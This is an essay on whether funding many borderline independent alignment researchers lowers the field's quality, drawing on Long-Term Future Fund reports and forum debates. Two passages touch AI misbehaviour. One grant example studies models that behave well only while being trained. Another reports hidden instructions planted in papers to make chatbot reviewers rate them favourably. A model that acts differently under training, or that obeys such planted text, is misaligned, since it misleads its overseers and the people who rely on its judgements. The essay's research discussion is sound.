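# Does funding many marginal independent researchers dilute alignment research?

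## How independent alignment researchers are funded, and where the bar lies

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Many alignment researchers work for companies, universities or nonprofits. Independent researchers instead work on individual grants, which they often apply for before they have a track record. Grantmakers and researchers disagree about whether funding more of them helps. Some expect that a few will do important work that nobody else would have done. Others fear dilution, a fall in the field's quality when weak work makes good work harder to find, judge or reward.

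Much of what outsiders know about these grants comes from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants from 2017 until it closed in 2026. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The LTFF could fund anything that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, but in its later years it focused mostly on risks from AI. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 each.

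Such a grant mostly pays for the researcher's time. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), a report on eleven months of the fund's payouts, describes one researcher, Logan Smith, who had received $40,000 every six months for two years. Joshua Clymer got only $1,500, to rent computing power for a first technical safety project. For stipends, the fund manager Oliver Habryka started from what the person could earn in industry and took off 30 percent. He wanted to pay enough to keep talented people from simply leaving for industry, without attracting people who were looking for a salary without a supervisor. Some stipends were upskilling grants, which pay people to learn alignment research, so the funder has to judge these grants by what the recipients may do later.

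### How the fund scored an application

In August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, two managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), described how the fund decided on applications in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* Each application had one manager in charge, the "principal investigator", who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold, the funding bar.

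The height of the bar depended on money. Suppose the managers rank every application by its average score and pay from the top down. At some point the money runs out, and the score at that point is the bar. A marginal grant is one close to it, which a little more or less money would decide. "Marginal" therefore describes a place in a queue. How good an application in that place is depends on who else is queueing and on how much the fund has raised. (There was a floor: the managers said they would refuse any project they expected to do net harm, whatever their budget.)

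The scores were rough. Managers mostly wanted to know whether an application would clear the bar, so they took little care over the exact score when the answer was obvious. The average also often combined very few scores. Asya Bergal, the fund's outgoing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that by default only one manager looked at an application, with the chair as a second reviewer, and that managers generally gave the work three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, replied that this shortage of time pushed the fund towards individuals, because a new organisation with a large budget takes longer to assess, and towards people whom the managers or their friends already knew. When several managers scored an application and disagreed, the fund leaned towards those that one manager loved and the others felt neutral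 about. This followed the theory of hits-based giving, that a few large successes can make up for many failures.

### What a lower bar buys

The LTFF's bar was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. The fund raised it because it had less money to give. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been large donors to this kind of work, collapsed in November 2022, and the LTFF ran short of cash in 2023. By the fund's own estimate, the first rise would have excluded 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022, if its managers scored grants consistently throughout. The bar peaked around September 2023. By the spring of 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported, new donations had let the fund lower the bar to about its early 2023 level, which would be 2.5. The fund also became somewhat stricter about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt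 to work out what a neural network computes internally, because other funders and employers had moved into that area.

To show donors what these numbers meant, Parikh ranked all applications from the previous six months by score and added up their costs from the top. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each band of the ranking, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional grants. Each row below describes a grant that the fund would make only if it raised about the amount on the left for a six-month period.

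| Money for six months | Funding bar | One of the fictional grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a year, for a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science to look independently for new ways in which leading models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year, for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability |
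| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for nine months, for a gifted recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a year, for a computer science PhD graduate to move into agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, after an earlier upskilling grant without substantial results |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $40,000 for six months, for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution |

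The most awkward example is the $85,000 grant. The fund had already paid this person to learn machine learning safety, with little to show for it, and at its 2022 bar would have paid them again for a whole year in a different and more theoretical field. The $10 million tier also includes $2,000 for a student to present an alignment paper at a conference, although the managers did not think the research especially useful. But these examples are composites, and they leave out most of what the managers knew about each applicant, which mattered a great deal in the real decisions. The fund had also never spent $7.5 million in six months while the bar was at 2.0, because too few applications cleared even that bar.

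In the same Long-Term Future Fund post, Zhang also described the kind of applicant who falls near the funding bar. A student about to graduate from an Ivy League university, or a recent graduate, asks for a stipend to do independent research. The applicant may have a fairly prominent mentor who likes the project, while the fund's managers and some of its advisers do not. Or the applicant may want to take an introductory course in AI safety, or to read and think about which catastrophic risks matter most before changing career. The applicant shows signs of interest, perhaps membership of a reading group, and of above-average ability, "but nothing exceptional". Zhang put the median application of this kind a bit below 2.5 and just above the bar of 2.0. The same person with the same proposal would therefore probably have received a grant in the summer of 2022 and a rejection a year later.

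By late 2024, borderline applicants looked stronger, at least on paper. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024) lists lightly fictionalised projects that the fund's managers had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. One is a $60,000 stipend for six months of independent research on whether language models can distinguish their training from their later use, which bears on whether a model could behave well only while it is being trained. That applicant had published in major machine learning venues and had expanded a volunteer programme from 20 people to more than 150. Another is $6,000 for someone with a full-time job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The list does not separate the acceptances from the rejections, and its purpose was to attract donations. Still, the first applicant, with several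 papers, had a much stronger record than the student with a reading group, who was also marginal.

### How many grants, and how fast they grew

In 2020 the LTFF ran three application rounds a year. It received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and let people apply at any time. From March 2022 to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Applications had grown fourfold, and the share that succeeded had risen from 16 percent to 30 percent.

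The fund's rising acceptance rate could equally mean that it accepted weaker applicants or that better people applied. Zhang and Parikh thought that both the number and the quality of applications had risen in 2023, though they were asking for donations when they said so. Bergal, who was leaving and had less reason to flatter the fund, listed many failings, including slow replies, a tired team, and a culture that had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". But she said she had no particular reason to think the quality of its grants had declined. She had seen more of the applications than almost anyone, though this was only her impression and she gave no measurement of results.

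The payout reports show that both grantmaking and the acceptance rate then fell. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants, $12.16 million paid out and an acceptance rate of 37.4 percent for January 2022 to April 2023. (Bergal's figures for an overlapping year give a lower rate of 30 percent, so the two tallies presumably count applications differently.) From May 2023 to March 2024, there were 141 grants, $5.36 million was paid out, and the acceptance rate was 19.3 percent. Excluding desk rejections, which are applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation, the acceptance rate fell from 50.0 percent to 23.7 percent.

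These two reports cover 27 months and 468 grants, more than half of the grants the LTFF made in nine years. Any effect its funding had on the field should come largely from the people it paid in those 27 months. The LTFF made most of these grants before its bar reached its peak.

### The closure of the LTFF and its successors

In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) stepped down together. Parikh, who led the fund by then, gave his own reasons in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. AI safety had few other funders when the LTFF began, but now several ran large programmes, including grants for people changing career. The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics had created legal and reputational trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the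 fund, and this had begun to affect which grants Parikh would consider. He did not cite a fall in the quality of the research. He retired the name because he thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should build its own record.

The managers assigned roughly $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million or so to existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to starting the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds launched the new fund with a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, formerly head of an AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation. Individuals can apply at any time, and grants will typically be below $150,000. The team expects most grants to achieve little or nothing. Its emphasis differs from the LTFF's in that it most wants to back founders, because it thinks the field already has plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling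 grants but too few organisations to hire the people who complete them. An independent researcher who plans to stay independent fits that aim less well. The team promised the first of its quarterly reports before the end of 2026.

Most of the $2.8 million was to pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026 and that also accepts individuals. Each evaluator submits their own priority order for projects, so there is no common score or single bar. In such an order, project A gets money until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar to project B, then both get money, and so on down the list. Funders submit orders too, and can include evaluators they trust, who then direct part of their budget. When two parties want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if a funder with $2 million would give a researcher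 up to $100,000 and a funder with $1 million would give up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone.

Nobody on Lightcone Commons can block a grant that someone else wants to make, which may matter more for borderline researchers than any other part of the design. Under the LTFF's procedure, a project scored +5 by one manager and −1 by another averaged 2.0 and failed to meet the bar of 2.5. On Lightcone Commons, the enthusiast can fund the project despite the sceptic's doubts.

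Habryka expected participants to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round, including up to $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct. They need not read every application, a rule that responds to problems in the 2026 round of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses an earlier version of the same method. Zvi Mowshowitz, a first-round evaluator for Lightcone Commons, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the fund's evaluators had more than 200 applications to read even after a first filter. They were nominally allowed 30 hours, about nine minutes for each application. He thought the process "was clearly breaking down". By mid-November 2026 Lightcone Commons had announced on its home page, *The commons without the tragedy*,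 that the first round's grants were decided, and had published a report on them.

How many lower-ranked applicants these funders can support will depend, as it did in 2022, on the wealth of a few donors. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the companies' employees have much of their wealth tied to AI.

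## The case that funding more researchers lowers the field's quality

A weak grant wastes money. People who worry about dilution think it also makes it harder for good researchers to find each other, and each other's work, by adding to the bad work they have to search through. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher then funded by a grant from the LTFF, gave the fullest version of this argument in July 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Oddly, he gave it in the comments on his own post, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), in which he told donors that this was a good time to give. When a reader asked about government funding, he answered that he would rather the field had no money than public money. Someone asked how $100 billion a year could leave alignment research worse off.

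### The median researcher problem

Wentworth started from the claim that typical researchers in a technical field decide which work catches on, whatever the best researchers think of it. He calls this the median researcher problem. His example was psychology before its replication crisis, in which many well-known findings failed when other teams repeated the experiments. The best psychologists understood enough statistics to recognise the bad studies, but the typical psychologist did not, so the studies spread anyway.

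Wentworth expected that if a government spent $100 billion a year on alignment, projects that were nominally about alignment but basically useless would soon make up more than 90 percent of the field. The people running those projects would decide what counted as success, and their standards would have nothing to do with solving the problem. They would defend those standards, as he thought established psychologists had done when they argued that replication was a bad test. Attention, and then grant money, would go to work that met the new standards, so anyone doing useful work would have to game the system to get funded. New researchers would mostly learn from people doing useless work. A politician who knew nothing about alignment would either hand out money for political reasons or ask an expert, who would probably belong to the 90 percent.

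Wentworth compared this with cancer research. Cancer treatments pass clinical trials less often than other treatments, and he thought it plausible that the field could lose nine tenths of its funding with little effect except a return to a normal pass rate. But he accepted that cancer research makes steady progress despite the waste, because trials eventually show whether a treatment works. Alignment researchers can measure how today's models behave, but they can't yet run an equivalent trial on a system far more capable than its supervisors.

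Wentworth feared that with public funding, people would still do good research, but hardly anyone would notice it or build on it. When a commenter challenged him to name one kind of research that public funding would prevent, he called this the wrong question and pointed to the folk tale of the leprechaun. In the usual version, a man makes a leprechaun show him which bush has gold under it, ties a red garter to the bush and goes home for a spade. When he returns, every bush in the field has a red garter, so he cannot find the gold even though it is still there.

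He limited the argument in ways that matter for small grants. The $100 billion a year in his example is more than 2,800 times what the LTFF paid out in nine years. He also thought existing private funders were much better than a government would be, because they had understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable. "A little crap research mostly doesn't matter," he wrote, as long as competent researchers can get on with their work. The harm begins when those researchers have trouble finding each other, when most newcomers learn to do bad research, or when an outsider who asks a random expert usually gets a bad answer. Even with $100 billion a year, he was unsure whether the effect on alignment research alone would be negative. He expected net harm mainly because the money would also speed up the development of more capable AI.

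Wentworth's argument therefore gives little direct reason to refuse a borderline applicant $40,000. It suggests that one more weak project uses only a stipend and some reading time until the share of weak projects in the field passes some threshold. After that, each one also helps set the standards by which people judge everyone else. Wentworth did not say where the threshold lies, and the only proportion he gave, 90 percent, describes a field that has already passed it.

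### Replies to Wentworth

Some LessWrong users doubted that the median researcher has so much influence. When Wentworth later restated the claim, one of them argued that the heads of research groups matter more, because a head who discourages bad practice can get good work out of ordinary researchers. Another remembered a researcher who knew before the replication crisis that his field's foundations were shaky but carried on because that was how the field worked. If such cases are common, the trouble in psychology came less from ignorance of statistics than from what universities and journals rewarded. Independent researchers have no group head to discourage bad practice, and the closest equivalent is a funder who decides whether to renew their grant.

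Interpretability has had the kind of influx that Wentworth feared, though a far smaller one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, an older academic field, that interpretability trainees ignore mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. (Transformer, a publication on AI, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of AI safety research.) That looks like Wentworth's picture of newcomers learning from the wrong people. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and considers the surge of interest in interpretability misguided, blamed the leaders of Anthropic and the grantmakers around them. On his account, a few influential people made the subject popular and the median researcher followed them.

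In a different objection to Wentworth, a commenter argued that machine learning is enormous and runs largely on public money, yet still makes good progress. The commenter suggested that this is because experiments quickly show what works and the top conferences reject about three quarters of submissions. Wentworth replied that feedback is worst where the danger is greatest. If people can see a problem coming, he argued, they will deal with it without much special research, so a field that only works where feedback is good will neglect whatever is most likely to kill us. He conceded that interpretability can have good feedback and still lay foundations for the harder problems.

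I read this exchange as narrowing the worry.

 

Dilution should do less harm in experimental work on current models, where feedback from experiments helps expose mistakes, as it does in machine learning generally. Theoretical work gets much less of this feedback, so Wentworth's argument is strongest there. One of the LTFF's fictional marginal grants would fund such work, providing $85,000 for a year of agent foundations research by someone with no substantial results so far.

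The commenter who had issued the challenge asked whether Wentworth had any evidence beyond "an anecdotal leprechaun", and offered a simpler model in which a field's output of good research depends on how clearly its ideas can be tested against reality, who joins early, and how many secure research posts exist. France has unusually many permanent, state-funded posts for its population, and its mathematicians had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the United States. Another commenter objected that mathematicians can check a proof, whereas the mathematics in an alignment paper can be valid but irrelevant to real AI systems. The French example is also a poor match for independent research, because a six-month stipend offers almost no job security.

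The same critic also questioned Wentworth's faith in private funders. After talking to them, the critic had concluded that most rely on superficial markers and rarely look closely at technical details, so spreading the money more evenly would probably do little worse. If so, private money is less of a safeguard than Wentworth supposed, and his argument applies to the LTFF more than he thought.

### What Oliver Habryka has said

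Oliver Habryka, who managed LTFF grants before he launched Lightcone Commons, raised a narrower concern in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, where the fund's managers took questions from the public. On 5 September he wrote that the LTFF was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. The managers had been too overwhelmed to discuss grants much, so they had had few chances even to disagree. Two days later he estimated that the volume of grants had grown about fivefold in one to two years. Because the fund was short of staff, he wanted donors to give it a "somewhat modest but not huge" amount.

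These comments are about overloaded evaluators. An overloaded fund will make more mistakes, but Habryka did not say that weak grantees were lowering the standard of the field, nor did he make Wentworth's claim about typical researchers. He was enthusiastic about many of the applicants. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, identified him as the manager who had called some of the unfunded projects "among the best historical grant opportunities" of his time as a grantmaker.

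### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

Habryka did think that quality had fallen in one programme, AI Safety Camp, a part-time online course in which a "research lead" proposes a project and the organisers find people, often newcomers, to work on it. In January 2024 Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors announced in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they were running the ninth edition, with 130 participants and 26 projects, without funds. They needed $28,000 in donations to run even a minimal camp the following year.

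The camp's organisers had commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, whose preliminary estimate was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. According to Linsefors, the calculation used the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants and assumed that 5 to 10 percent of them would become researchers. Pairing the low budget with the low success rate gives $12,000 per researcher, and pairing the high budget with the high rate gives $30,000. The opposite pairings give $6,000 and $60,000.

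Thomas Kwa objected that a few researchers produce most of the value in a field, so a funder should estimate the total value of the research instead of the number of researchers. He found only two papers from the camp dated 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop, although the most recent camp he counted had 52 participants. He also expected the best applicants to choose MATS, a more prestigious programme that pairs junior researchers with established mentors. Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who had just given the camp €5,000, replied that the list contained only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly dropped. He credited the camp with starting a project that he was still pursuing at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

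Habryka's comment, which Caleb Parikh copied into the discussion on 27 January, concerned an earlier application to the LTFF. He had looked at each of the research leads and their teams, and almost none excited him. He considered funding only the good teams, but found too few of them and recommended against a grant. He still felt good about the LTFF's grants to earlier camps, but he thought the leads had become markedly worse, so he could no longer infer much about the camp's future from its past results. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, the organisers thanked him for the detail and wrote that, until then, they had only been able to tell donors that he was not very interested in most of the projects.

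Linsefors defended the low bar. She agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average than those in MATS. But she argued that anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS deserve money must believe both that only top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first and called the second "kind of insane". Some of the camp's participants had later got into MATS. The camp also recruited its leads from outside the small group of well-known mentors, so it did not take up those mentors' time. She required each lead to have thought about AI risk and to be able to explain why the project might reduce it.

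Peter Barnett, who had attended the camp in 2021, came closest to Wentworth's argument. He worried about its projects on stopping AI development, partly because newcomers might not realise how unusual the views behind them were among AI safety researchers. Ellen answered that he had chosen these projects carefully and limited their scope. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good on balance, as did most of the former participants who commented, although people who disliked a course are less likely to comment. By December 2024 the camp's organisers were raising money for an eleventh edition.

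### Adverse selection

Kwa put the chance that funders had some good reason for refusing the camp at more than 30 percent. A funder with a low bar has to make this kind of guess all the time, because it tends to receive the applications that better-informed funders turned down, a problem called adverse selection. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch Zhang (2023) described donors who funded projects because they were confident that the LTFF would fund them and knew they could pay sooner. One of the fund's managers found that the LTFF had already rejected several of these projects. The donors could not easily have known, because the fund seldom publishes its reasons for a rejection, which may involve private information about the applicant.

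The problem grows with the number of funders. Suppose a project falls below every funder's bar, but each funder, judging independently, has a 20 percent chance of overrating it enough to pay. With five funders, the chance that at least one pays is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, therefore advises new grantmakers to be suspicious of their own enthusiasm when their peers do not share it. Lightcone Commons is exposed to this error because no evaluator can block another's grant. But having many independent funders also gives an excellent project that most of them underrate a better chance of funding, which Zhang named as an advantage.

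A lenient funder faces more adverse selection when more of its applicants have already applied to a stricter one. In 2023, few may have done so. An organiser of the Nonlinear Network, another funding round, wrote in reply to Wentworth's post that most of its roughly 500 applicants had not applied to funders such as the LTFF. Bergal estimated an overlap of around 10 percent between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and those of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. Rejections can also be mistaken. Zhang described an applicant whose history had worried him. Another funder funded the applicant without making the same checks, and as far as Zhang could later tell, none of the problems he had feared occurred.

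Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for small grants, doubted that funders should put much effort into avoiding adverse selection. In his example, 100 projects include one worth +1,000, four worth −100 and 95 worth nothing. Funding them all yields +600, while a careful funder who picks ten may miss the one worth +1,000. If instead two projects are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, funding everything yields −1,000, and screening becomes essential. Chen guessed that reality looks more like the first case. Jeff Kaufman pointed out that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grantmaker can fund someone who does real damage, for instance by spreading dangerous information. Most borderline research stipends carry little risk of that kind, so Chen's first case seems to fit them better.

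### The time of evaluators and readers

Even a harmless application takes time to judge. The LTFF had 1.5 full-time staff and received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. Assuming a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year, the staff had less than three and a half hours for each application, including all correspondence and administration.

Stein-Perlman thinks grantmakers should spend little time on borderline cases. Suppose a grantmaker finds a project ten times as good as one at the funding bar and moves $1 million to it. The gain is worth $9 million of grants at the bar. Correctly funding a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the bar, or correctly refusing one that is half as good, gains only $500,000 by the same measure, so finding the excellent project is worth 18 times as much. On these numbers, if an evaluator could have used an hour to find something outstanding, spending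 it on a marginal applicant loses far more value than the hour's wage.

Raising the bar does not solve this, because some applications will always fall near it. Daniel Eth, another LTFF manager, thought the higher bar in 2023 had slowed decisions because the borderline projects were better and mistakes mattered more. But a low bar can attract more applicants in later years. One commenter on Wentworth's post blamed the crowded rounds of 2023 on FTX's earlier generosity, which had encouraged people to enter the field before the money disappeared. Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka also ran, had $5 million to distribute that year and received 600 applications for a total of about $150 million.

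Competition has since increased, with applications to MATS rising about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Alex Altair, an independent researcher recruiting for his own team, told the publication that it is much easier to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger from the beginning. A crowded field may therefore hurt unknown researchers most, including the good ones a low bar is meant to help.

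Chatbots add to reviewers' load because they speed up writing a plausible proposal much more than they speed up judging one. A fluent, well-organised application is also no longer much evidence that the applicant spent time on it. Scott Alexander, who runs a small-grants programme covering many fields, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) he wrote that a few of the rejected applicants had "LLM psychosis", meaning delusions that conversations with a chatbot cause or feed, and urged them to get help. He did not say how many applications AI had written. He also said that he had turned down some great ideas because his team could not examine them in enough depth.

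Overworked academics are also increasingly handing peer reviews to ChatGPT, according to Transformer. ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice and forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers that would make a chatbot review them favourably. One of Wentworth's critics attributed the health of machine learning partly to selective conferences, but these can filter out weak work only if someone competent reads the papers.

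## The case for funding many unproven researchers

People who want to fund more borderline researchers mostly accept that the typical one will achieve little. They think a few will achieve enough to justify funding all the rest, and that nobody can reliably identify those few from their applications.

### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, set out the general idea in *Hits-based giving* (2016). He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another that had a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about the expected result should be indifferent between them. Karnofsky suspected that the best opportunities look more like the second grant, partly because donors can support early and unpopular ideas more easily than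 governments or investors can. As examples of successes that could make up for many failures, he pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.

Famous successes don't reveal how many failures there were for each one. In December 2016 Peter Wildeford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out, and offered $1,500 to get it done. The question still mattered to grantmakers seven years later. When someone asked in the LTFF's September 2023 question session how the fund compared with others, Linch Zhang said that some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants looked rather bad to him. He would have forgiven that if the fund had also produced more hits, but he had seen little evidence that it did. (He was, of course, judging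 a competitor.)

Karnofsky was willing to fund grants without strong evidence or expert agreement, but he wanted a trusted specialist who knew the subject deeply and was very excited about the grant. The typical applicant near the LTFF's bar was a student whose proposal didn't excite the managers. Hits-based giving accepts a small chance of success only if the success would be large. It therefore gives a funder good reason to back an unconventional proposal that one manager strongly favours, but much less reason to lower the bar for everyone.

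The Transformative AI Fund adopted the same approach in 2026. It expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and relies on "the occasional home run" to make up for them. It tells donors who disagree that this may be a good reason to give elsewhere. Part of its case is that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens at all, and many large funders don't make grants that small. It also takes applications from anyone, because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects its staff would never have thought to ask for. How well this works will depend on the judgement of a new team. Giving What We Can, which assesses charitable funds for donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it can't carry over its evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund.

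### Exploration

Alignment researchers don't agree on a method, and many think their colleagues' approaches cannot work. A funder who backs only the most popular approaches gets nothing if those all fail. This is a reason to pay for many different attempts, as the LTFF did early on. Its *April 2019 grant recommendations* include $30,000 each for three people doing independent theoretical research. Nikhil Kunapuli was studying how organisms and ecosystems stay robust when conditions change. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally, and David Girardo was drawing on category theory and neuroscience. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended all three, found their directions promising and said he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them.

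Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people don't finish the job in a quarter of the time. He said each new researcher with a strong vision sets off in a new direction. He thought that none of five such researchers (Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy) sped up the others much, though assistants and operations staff might double one visionary's speed. He had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in one direction, without success.

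At least two of those five, Wentworth and Kosoy, had received LTFF grants, so small grants can evidently reach the people Soares had in mind. But he wrote the post as a warning about time. If every approach took 30 years to succeed, adding a thousand researchers would not bring success any sooner than 30 years after the first one started. More attempts save time only if some approaches are shorter than others, and each added attempt saves less than the one before. If each approach takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, one researcher needs 30 years on average. With three researchers on separate approaches, the fastest needs 20 years on average, with nine 14, and with nineteen 12.

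Funding more researchers may do more for the quality of the best result. One commenter on Soares's post simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few values are far larger than the rest, and found that the best draw grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws. How close the growth is to proportional depends on how heavy the tail is. In a Pareto distribution, for example, the expected best of *n* draws grows roughly as *n*^(1/α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Ten times as many draws make the best draw about eight times as large if α is 1.1, but only about three times as large if α is 2.

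These sums assume that the hundredth researcher comes from the same distribution as the first. But a funder has already picked the applicants it considers most promising, so lowering the bar adds people with worse prospects, unless the funder's ranking is close to random. Soares also thought people with an intuition worth following were rare. Exploration is a much stronger reason to fund an odd idea from someone with such an intuition than to fund another newcomer who will work on a popular topic.

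### Finding out who is good

A first grant also lets both the funder and the researcher find out whether the researcher is good at alignment research. Someone who has never done it can't show this beforehand, but a six-month stipend gives them time to try. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023), an appeal for donations by Zhang, gives this as one reason to support the fund, since early money lets applicants test their fit and prepare to approach larger funders.

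Funding an unproven researcher is a cheap experiment because the funder can stop paying if the work is poor. Suppose a funder gives 20 people $40,000 each and only one turns out to be exceptional. Finding that person has cost $800,000, which is worthwhile if their career is worth $10 million to the field but not if it is worth $500,000. The funder also has to recognise the exceptional researcher and stop funding the others. The LTFF's fictional $85,000 grant to someone whose earlier upskilling grant had produced little illustrates how funding can continue after a disappointing trial. In theoretical work, where results are hard to judge, six months may be too short to tell whether a researcher is exceptional.

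Other organisations now run this test, often with more support. Zhang wrote in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* (2024) that the fund would make fewer grants to people just starting out, because courses and mentoring programmes such as MATS had taken over much of that work. He admitted that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor", and thought that trainees benefited from mentors and structure. The fund would favour mid-career people and those with some training, who could do useful research straight away. More than two thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to the LTFF, many with competitive applications.

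### What is a marginal researcher worth?

During the September 2023 question session, a user called porby asked how much extra money in 2028 would be as valuable to the field as one more full-time AI safety researcher starting in 2023. Daniel Eth, then a guest manager at the LTFF, answered on 6 September with a short calculation.

He assumed that a marginal alignment researcher costs about $100,000 a year. A $1 million endowment earning 10 percent a year would cover that forever, so he treated a researcher funded in perpetuity as equivalent to $1 million in 2023. At the same rate of return, that grows to about $1.6 million by 2028, which he rounded to between $1 million and $2 million. He thought some researchers might be worth ten times as much, and a rare few a hundred times. Lauro Langosco, another guest manager, gave a "wild guess" of $500,000 to $10 million, with 90 percent confidence.

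Eth described the 10 percent as the long-run return on American shares after inflation. The historical figure is closer to 7 percent after inflation and 10 percent before it. He also acknowledged that nobody works forever, and that AI might end a researcher's career early. Changing these two assumptions moves the answer by a factor of about three:

| Return and length of career | Value in 2023 | Value in 2028 |
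|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, forever (Eth's assumptions) | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 7 percent, forever | $1.4 million | $2.0 million |
| 10 percent, 20 years | $0.85 million | $1.4 million |
| 10 percent, 5 years | $0.38 million | $0.61 million |

He also assumed that in 2028 AI safety would still have one dominant donor, that donors would have similar opportunities, and that AI would not have made the world too strange for the comparison. One of his examples was being able to pay for AI labour to do research, a possibility that was easier to set aside in 2023 than it is now.

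Whatever its other inputs, Eth's calculation starts from a researcher's pay. He was valuing someone whom a funder can only just justify paying for another year. By definition, that person's research is worth about what the funder pays, $100,000 a year, so the net gain from funding it is close to zero, as Eth pointed out in a footnote. His $1.6 million figure is therefore no evidence that marginal researchers have produced that much benefit. He was also describing someone with stronger signs of ability than the student with a reading group. For grants to such students, he wrote, most of the expected benefit came from the chance that the person would turn out to be "surprisingly good at alignment research".

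### Independence from AI companies and from existing networks

AI companies employ many of the field's researchers, and some people fund outsiders for that reason alone. In *A qualitative case*, Zhang argued that anyone hoping for a job at a company has a reason not to criticise it, and that several large funders have investments in AI companies or friends who lead them. He estimated that $1 million a year would pay for about ten person-years of work, perhaps five to ten people in training or changing career and two to five full-time independent researchers. He didn't think a funder of this size would come close to balancing the companies' influence, but he preferred it to having no such funder.

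Lawrence Chan, who evaluated many of the LTFF's AI safety applications in 2023, thought that a shortage of grants was pushing people into AI companies. He knew of people interviewing for teams at Anthropic that make models more capable, because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety and couldn't find another one. He also strongly suspected that, of the applicants he wanted to fund but couldn't, a good fraction would be less likely to join a leading AI company if they got a grant. Chan himself had turned down an offer from Anthropic.

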